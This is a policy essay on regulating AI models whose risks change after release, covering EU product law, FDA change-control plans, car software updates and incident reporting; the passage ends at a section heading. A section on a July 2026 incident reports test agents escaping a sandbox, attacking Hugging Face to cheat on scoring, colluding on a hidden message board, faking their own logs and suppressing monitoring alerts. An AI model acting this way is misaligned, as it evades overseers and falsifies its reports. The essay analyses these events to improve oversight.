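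Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers add protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. This developer might have treated 8% as its practical limit. Choosing the buffer's size is hard because a buffer that is more than enough for one risk could be useless for another. UK AISI found that more computation increased the time horizon for hacking sevenfold, while McFadyen and colleagues found that it barely improved results on SWE-Bench Pro.

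The alternative is to test again later. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody re-examines a model when only the agent software around it has changed. They suspect that rewriting this software can keep extending an unchanged model's capabilities, up to some ceiling, but have not tested this. The six-monthly updates in the EU's Code of Practice partly meet their objection, because the schedule does not depend on retraining.

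### Risks can also fall

A provider that hosts its own model can correct it for everyone at once. After OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, every user had the repaired version. Safeguards can therefore be stronger a year after release than at the start, if somebody keeps looking for weaknesses and the provider acts on what they find.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. RAND notes that hacking challenges measure only the attacker's gain, so they may overstate how much the overall danger has grown. Defenders also have time to find and patch flaws in the months between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open-weight one. This helps only organisations that use the time, and the gap has been getting shorter.

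A model also adds less risk once equally capable models are easy to get. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, comparing it with existing open-weight models. This is a fair way to judge one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the capabilities available to the public can grow a little with each release without any developer feeling responsible for the total increase.

### Risks before release

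Product law focuses on the moment of sale. This works for products like kettles, because a faulty prototype endangers only the people in the laboratory, but an AI model can harm people far away while it is still in development. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that such a model could escape its developer's control, or that somebody could steal it and use it to help make weapons. They also warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a developer's own test.

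Developers already rely heavily on their models to write code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. The figure does not distinguish released models from unreleased ones. If an unreleased model writes code for the systems that train and test its successors, it could introduce a serious flaw into those systems before anyone has signed a declaration about the model.

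In some industries, regulators supervise development as well as the finished product. Kierans and colleagues write that aviation software standards require documentation throughout a program's life, so that authorities can audit how the developer built it. They also note that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if the plant's security was inadequate. The American state laws move toward supervising development by covering internal use.

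### Don't cars, drugs and software do this too?

Other products also turn out to be more dangerous than they seemed. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Takata's airbags could explode after years of heat and humidity. A severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used in many programs, went unnoticed for about eight years. Regulators did not conclude from these cases that certification was pointless, so it is reasonable to ask why AI should be different.

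Much of the difference between AI models and other products in how their risks change after release is a matter of degree. GPT-4o's behaviour changed for hundreds of millions of people in two days, whereas Takata's airbags took years to deteriorate. Altered weights spread more easily than altered cars because copying a file takes almost no effort, but the same is true of ordinary software.

A model also differs from a drug, a software library or an airbag in what its maker could have found out before release. Vioxx was equally dangerous throughout its time on the market, and a longer trial would have revealed the danger sooner. Anyone who read Log4j's code carefully could have found its flaw. Engineers can imitate the ageing of an airbag by heating it in a damp chamber. But the developer in the worked example could not have measured the 25% success rate by testing for longer before release,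 because the rate depended on software that nobody had written yet.

The closest comparison may be a laptop, which also runs programs that nobody had written when it went on sale. Its safety certificate lasts because it covers electric shocks and fire, which new programs hardly affect, and the maker does not have to predict what people will do with the machine. AI laws, however, require developers to assess what people could do with a model. A declaration limited to the weights and the original test results would stay true for as long as the laptop's certificate, but it would leave out most of the dangers that led legislators to regulate these models.

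## How does product law treat products that change after sale?

Under EU law, a large enough change to a product already on sale, called a substantial modification, creates a new product. Whoever makes the change becomes the manufacturer of the new product and must assess it, sign a declaration of conformity and accept liability for it.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, quotes three criteria for such a change from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. Finally, someone must supply the changed product to others or, under some laws, put it into service.

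Replacing a kettle's worn cord with an identical one is only maintenance. But if a company buys old 1,500-watt kettles, fits 3,000-watt heating elements and resells them, it has made a new product, because the extra current could overheat the wiring. The company must repeat the heating and overload tests, but it can reuse the original results for anything the new element doesn't affect.

The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation will put a similar definition of "substantial modification" into law from January 2027. The AI Act already has one for high-risk systems. It treats a modification as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

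Under this definition, if a provider of recruitment software writes in its first assessment that it will retrain the system every year on new applications, and assesses the effects, the retraining is not a substantial modification. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment. Since most of them will assess their own systems, they will often also be the first to judge whether a later change is covered by it.

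A change of purpose can count as a change to the product even if nobody alters the software. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company whose personnel department uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. CERRE is less sure about milder cases, such as staff using a general assistant to summarise CVs.

### The one-third rule

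General-purpose models don't undergo conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a changed model against. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that happens. The Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The guidelines treat a provider's own changes differently from changes made by others. A model's life begins with its main training run, and any later changes by the provider are part of the same model. OpenAI's five updates to GPT-4o would therefore count as one model. If a model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. This avoids arguments about which update created a new model, but it means that no update automatically requires a full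 new assessment.

Anyone else who modifies the model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's (2025) indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A model with 300 billion weights trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule of thumb. The threshold would then be a third of that, or 1 × 10²⁵. The costs below assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

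| Further training by someone else | Operations | Share of original | Approximate cost | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00006% | $25 | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 12% | $5 million | No |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 36% | $15 million | Yes |

Ten million tokens are more than enough to train many open-weight models to stop refusing dangerous requests. Reaching the threshold would take more than 500,000 times as much training. Even a skilled attacker who spent $5 million teaching the model biology or hacking would stay well below it.

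The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It also expects anyone who crosses the threshold to have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. But these reasons concern the scale of the modification, and a model's danger can depend on what it learns from a few thousand examples.

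Oddly, the rule can also treat the same model differently depending on what the modifier knows. If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The $5 million fine-tune would then cross it, although the model and the risk are the same. The rule can also miss cumulative changes, since three companies that each add 20% in turn could all stay below the threshold, even though together they have changed the model a great deal.

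An earlier draft had a second test for modifiers. According to Hacker and Holweg, a company would have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Adding 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ would have met that test. The final text on modifiers has only the one-third test, which this addition would not meet because it is 22% of the original model's compute.

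A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently have this effect. The Commission may change its approach as the technology develops.

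The guidelines justify transferring responsibility partly on the ground that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. This seems to imply that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Its risk assessment should then cover fine-tunes that use little compute, much as OpenAI tested maliciously altered versions of gpt-oss before publishing it. That reading would be sensible, but it leaves nobody responsible for examining the altered model that people download.

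### Asking about consequences as well as compute

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second test. Anyone who modified a model would also carry out a "consequence scan", a short, structured assessment of what could go wrong. They adapt the scan from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become the provider, however little compute it had used.

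Two simpler rules were also considered. The first would treat every fine-tune as a substantial modification until tests showed otherwise. This would fit the Act's risk-based logic, but many small companies couldn't afford the tests. The second would use only a compute threshold, which is cheap and predictable. But it would miss small fine-tunes, which can cause emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. It would also miss changes that involve no training, such as a new system prompt or a weaker filter.

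Under their test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not normally make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be harmless, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. If an AI maintenance assistant used an outdated manual and a worker got hurt, they would leave the matter to ordinary liability law, because the fault lies in the choice of manual and tests of the model would probably miss it.

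This is a better test of danger than compute alone, but it relies on modifiers to report against their own interests. A company that finds a major risk takes on new duties, so it has a reason to look less carefully. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to organise their work to avoid becoming providers, and think they should. A person who removes a model's safeguards on purpose won't do a scan. The proposal would therefore work best for established companies that customise models for customers, especially if an authority could ask to see the scan afterwards.

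The Act's rule on substantial modification mentions only high-risk systems, but Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. Otherwise, they argue, a company could fine-tune a powerful model into a "hate bot" and neither the company nor the original provider would have to assess the result. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the rule extends to models.

### Approving changes in advance

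The United States has a different solution for medical devices, many of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve before sale. A significant change normally requires a new application, which is a problem for software that improves through retraining. In 2022 Congress added *§ 360e–4* to the U.S. Code. It lets a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and have them authorised together with the device.

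The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain for devices that use AI. The agency issued a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises that version. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan has three parts:

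- a description of the changes, such as retraining on new images or accepting photographs from another make of camera
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, which must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. It recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the skin-cancer company couldn't use its plan to start diagnosing eye disease. If the agency has unresolved objections to the plan, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

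When an update is ready, the company checks whether the plan lists the change and then follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company records the results, updates the label where necessary and releases the new version without asking the FDA again. If the version fails, or the company wants to use a different method, the company will probably need to submit a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally unlawful, and the FDA can ask a court to stop the sales or have the devices seized.

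The statute also guards against a series of small changes gradually lowering the standard. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For that comparison, a company must use the earlier device as the FDA cleared it, without the changes made under its plan. AI developers face the same gradual lowering of the standard when they judge each model against the last one.

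### What a plan for a model would say

A developer could write a similar plan for a general-purpose model. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Planned change | Test before release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining to improve tone and helpfulness | Expert review and automated tests for flattery, dangerous advice and refusals | No score more than 2 points worse than at first release |
| Adjusting the filters on biology questions | 10,000 dangerous requests, including recently published jailbreaks | At most 1% get through |
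| Adding a tool, such as a web browser | The original cyberattack tests, repeated with the tool and 20 million tokens per task | At most 20% of attacks succeed |

For instance, the impact assessment would explain that looser biology filters should help students whose harmless questions the model had refused, but might also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The comparison with the first release is important because, if the limit applied only to the previous version, five updates could each lose two points and leave the model ten points worse.

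Such a plan would have helped with the GPT-4o update only if OpenAI had included a test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had doubts even without one, so a rule delaying release when testers have unexplained doubts might have been more useful than another pass mark.

The plan also applies only when the developer changes something, so it would not have required a new test in the earlier example, where cyberattacks succeeded more often a year after release with the same weights. It could add scheduled retests, such as one every three months with the best agent software then available. Even so, the developer could only promise to look for new dangers, because it could not describe them in advance.

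Two features of the FDA's system are harder to copy. A skin-cancer detector has an intended use that limits which changes are acceptable, but a general-purpose model has no comparable limit. The FDA also approves the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, providers that assess their own high-risk systems can rely on planned changes without such approval. A developer that approved its own plan could permit a very broad range of changes.

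### Updates to cars

Some software updates to cars directly affect safety. In 2018 an update took 19 feet off the Tesla Model 3's stopping distance from 60 miles an hour in Consumer Reports' tests. UN Regulation No. 156 sets rules for such updates. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

A carmaker must first show an approval authority that it can manage updates safely. The authority then issues a certificate for the company's update system, valid for up to three years. Before each update, the carmaker must work out and record whether the new software affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or steering. If the update could affect compliance, the company must go back to the authority before releasing it. A change to the music player can be released without new approval.

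A car must be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails. Approved software also has an identification number, which changes when an update affects the approval. AI developers could easily number their models in the same way. If every version of GPT-4o had carried a public number, users and investigators could at least have known which version produced a harmful answer.

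Deciding which updates need approval is harder for AI models than for cars. A carmaker can compare an update with a list of technical requirements for brakes, steering and other systems. No such list exists for models, and retraining a model to be friendlier can affect its behaviour on subjects that seem unrelated. A developer could still test every update that changes the weights, safeguards or tools, and exempt those that change only the interface.

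### Fixing security flaws after sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It requires manufacturers to keep dealing with security flaws after sale. Duties to report certain flaws and incidents began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must set a support period of at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time. During that period it must look for vulnerabilities, including those in components from other companies, and fix them without delay. Security updates must normally be free, and each must stay available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later.

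The Act also has a rule on substantial modification that closely resembles the AI Act's. CERRE describes draft Commission guidance for assessing software updates by whether they create new routes of attack or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. These criteria would suit AI models better than a count of training operations, though the guidance covers only cybersecurity.

The Cyber Resilience Act probably covers a chatbot app on a phone, along with the remote computing the app needs, but it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act excludes open-source software that its developer doesn't supply commercially.

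Not every weakness in a model counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act addresses flaws like those that let attackers take over a ChatGPT Agent session. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison is less clearly covered, because the attacker hasn't compromised the product's own security. If a model merely gets better at hacking when users give it more computing time, there is no flaw to patch.

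### Liability while the maker keeps control

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates.

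A company that hosts its own model has this control for as long as it offers the model. Suppose an update makes a chatbot so eager to please that it encourages a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he has a heart attack. The company can't defend itself by showing that the original version would have told him to see a doctor. He would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that its advice caused the harm. But courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume some of these points in technically difficult cases.

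Manufacturers may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Under the new directive, the defect must have been undiscoverable for the whole time the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that hosts a model can't rely indefinitely on what researchers knew at release. Member states can restrict this defence further.

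The directive is much weaker for open weights. A developer can publish an improved version but can't make people replace copies they have already downloaded, so it may have little control after release. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer under the directive. Hacker and Holweg want the same modification to make a company both the new provider under the AI Act and the new manufacturer under liability law. This would be simpler, but using the compute threshold in the Commission's non-binding guidelines for both would shield many people from liability for dangerous changes that take little compute. Where product-safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, the directive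 uses a risk-based test similar to the Blue Guide's. Courts will have to decide whether the guidelines count as setting such a threshold. They would have good reason to decide that they don't, since the guidelines were written to allocate regulatory duties, not compensation.

Liability also covers only some of the harm that legislators worry about. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A hospital that loses money in a cyberattack can't claim under the directive, although an injured patient might. The prospect of such claims raises the expected cost of neglecting safety, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model.

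### Which rule reaches which change?

The rules cover changes made by the provider much better than changes that happen around it.

| How the risk changes | Most relevant rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Continuous risk assessment for models with systemic risk, and product liability | No fixed trigger for a full new assessment |
| Others alter it or build software around it | The one-third rule, or the high-risk rules if its purpose changes | Cheap fine-tunes and most agent software |
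| Users get more from it or bypass its safeguards | The Cyber Resilience Act for security flaws, and product liability while the provider keeps control | Better capabilities are not a flaw, and downloaded copies can't be recalled |
| Circumstances change | Continuous risk assessment for models with systemic risk | Nothing requires a new test when, say, the number of users triples |

Changes in circumstances are a problem even for fully assessed products. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to set alarms for the patient afterwards. The first system's provider releases a properly planned and tested update. The estimates become more accurate overall, but they no longer match what the alarm system was designed to use, so it misses patients who are getting worse. Neither system, considered separately, has undergone a substantial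 modification.

CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, while leaving routine changes alone. This would make the rules stricter, even though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which CERRE's paper appeared, would benefit from light rules on updates. For general-purpose models, the check would need to cover new agent software and new uses as well as the provider's own updates. Otherwise, a model whose weights never changed would always pass.

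## Can incident reports and recalls catch what certification misses?

Self-certification lets some unsafe products onto the market, so it needs ways to find them and to fix or remove them. American car law has well-developed rules for both. A carmaker that decides one of its models has a safety defect must tell NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, within five working days. Drivers can also complain to the agency. Since a scandal over Firestone tyres in 2000, manufacturers have also had to send it regular figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, so that its analysts can spot defects the company hasn't admitted.

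The five-day deadline is weak because it runs only from when the company concludes that there is a defect. For about a decade, some General Motors staff knew that the ignition switch in several small cars could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A 2008 training presentation told employees to avoid writing words such as "defect". The company began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund later linked 124 deaths to the switch. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, then the maximum.

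### Crash reports for automated cars

For automated driving, NHTSA requires crash reports without waiting for manufacturers to reach a conclusion. In June 2021, it ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes in which a self-driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact, whether or not the system was to blame. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until June 2025, when the agency extended the deadline to five days. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential.

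In the first ten months, companies reported 392 driver-assistance crashes, and Tesla reported 273 of them. NHTSA warned readers not to rank companies by these numbers. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA later found that even Tesla's count was incomplete, because the company mostly received data when a device such as an airbag had gone off, and airbags deploy in fewer than one in five police-reported crashes.

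The crash reports were still useful. Investigators examining Tesla's Autopilot reviewed 956 crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars by sending them a software update that added warnings and checks on the driver's attention. The recall was fast because owners did not have to visit a garage, but the update still had to be tested. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it worked, because some updated cars had also crashed.

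A company can also report an incident but leave out the most serious part. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars by software update, and later paid $1.5 million to the regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. Officials could establish what happened because the robotaxi's cameras had recorded it.

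### What AI developers must report

The AI laws are closer to the ordinary defect rule than to the crash-reporting order, because the developer first has to decide whether an event meets a legal definition. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. There are four kinds:

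- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

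Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone suffers harm.

The EU also defines serious incidents by their consequences. Under the AI Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". Signatories of the Code of Practice, however, have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked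 German wiki*.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would cover much more. Developers would have seven days to report a model that tries to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to computer systems, even if no harm follows. They would also have to report serious near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented harm.

None of these rules makes the individual reports public. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's reports contain little more than the date and a short description, and the state's annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. All three state laws cover models that a developer uses only internally, but EU law may not.

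### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face.

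METR later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some faked entries, all on a small scale.

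KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The victim noticed the problem, as the owner of a faulty kettle might, but this victim was a technology company with its own security staff. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages for two months, making about 18,000 posts. None of the monitoring in place caught this, The Next Web reports, and outside researchers eventually found it.

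### Did anyone have to report it?

The deadlines below count from 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement. The legal period would have started somewhat earlier, when the company first connected the attack with its tests.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Was the break-in reportable? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 5 August |
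| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Same definition as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 24 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same definition as California | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 24 July |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but fines only from August | Arguable | AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 26 July for a cybersecurity breach under the Code |
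| Federal AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Almost certainly | Secretary of Commerce | 28 July |

On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena are probably right that the exclusion doesn't apply. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

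They were less sure about deception because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked records that METR described on 26 August, after the hearing, make deception easier to argue, although the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system. The hardest element to prove is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody ordered could be evidence of that, but the damage was limited and the statute doesn't define "materially". Arnold and Llerena object that the state would often need a report to find out whether the developer had to send one.

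Under the European rules, the agents' access to five customer datasets may not count as serious harm to property, although the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better. The Act's duties also may not cover the research model to which OpenAI chiefly attributed the attack, because the company had never released it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the company could not have relied entirely on the argument about unreleased models.

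The federal bill also has an exception for tests, but it applies only if the test alone elicited the behaviour, the test was designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in use. OpenAI's test would fail at least the second condition. But the Secretary of Commerce would first have to designate the developers and models the law covers, which could take 180 days.

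### What the authorities did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Attorneys general from several states also demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

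Bonta's suit of 16 November relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators learned far more by questioning the company than mandatory reports or voluntary disclosure had revealed.

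The state is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the penalties could in theory reach $5 billion. An order to change practices would probably matter more than a $265,000 penalty.

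In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the suit. A company spokesman said it singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. His point about openness is fair, since a developer that had published nothing would have been harder to sue, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were poor.

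The European Commission could not yet fine model providers when the attack happened. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small technology companies that criticised Europe's response as "silence". By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised cyber activity by their systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

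### Do fewer reports mean fewer incidents?

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share the developer notices × share of those it reports

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, notices 60% of them and reports half of those, so the regulator receives 30 reports. The next year the developer has 200 incidents but has cut back its monitoring, so it notices only 20%. If it still reports half of those it notices, the regulator receives 20 reports, a third fewer than the year before, even though incidents have doubled.

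A developer may have commercial reasons to let incidents go undetected. Monitoring costs money, and each incident it finds may bring a report, bad publicity or a lawsuit. Reporting deadlines also start only when the company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one happened, so a company that doesn't read its logs can stay within the law for a long time. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments. If a reporting duty applies only when an assessment finds something, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies gain by skipping them or doing them badly.

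The obvious remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, has asked California to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI says its own improvements have required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research, and one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also hold back competitors with less money. The rule would be sensible for companies that run thousands of agents at once, even though that may be part of OpenAI's motive. A small developer running a few tests could comply much more cheaply.

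### Protecting people who report

American aviation reduces the fear of being punished for reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, though not if there was an accident or a crime. NASA receives tens of thousands of these reports a year.

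The federal AI bill would copy part of this. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to bring an enforcement action, except over the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm, and the developer would remain liable if other evidence proved the case. A developer that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

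Shielding developers from lawsuits based on their own incident reports would probably make those reports more candid, but the public would give up more than it does under the aviation scheme. That scheme protects individual employees, such as a pilot who reports a mistake, while this shield could protect a company whose managers caused an incident by ignoring warnings. California could sue such a company only if it found the evidence independently, and most of that evidence would be on the company's computers. A narrower shield, for companies that had met minimum monitoring standards, would reward openness without protecting careless companies.

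Whistleblowers can help when a company has noticed an incident and decided not to report it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 protects only some employees because late amendments narrowed eligibility. The EU's confidential channel is open to users as well as employees. However, neither SB 53 nor the EU channel helps with incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed.

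### Letting outsiders read the logs

Outside access to logs could show how many incidents a developer misses. Suppose an investigator reads a random sample of agents' records and finds ten incidents, of which the company's own monitoring had flagged four. The company is catching roughly 40%, so if it flagged 40 incidents that year, the true number was probably nearer 100. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but even a rough one would help a regulator judge whether a low incident count reflects safer models or weaker detection. The records would have to be stored where agents can't alter them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

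METR's investigation shows both the value and the weakness of access that depends on a company's consent. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, read more than a thousand unredacted records and discovered things that the public would otherwise not know. But OpenAI chose which dates the team examined, kept its own investigation and planned remedies out of scope, and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that the report mentions every important redaction. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

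This candour is admirable, but it also shows why investigators shouldn't need an invitation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can enter a site and demand records. It doesn't regulate airlines or need to stay on good terms with them. METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of AI incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

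### What a recall means for a model

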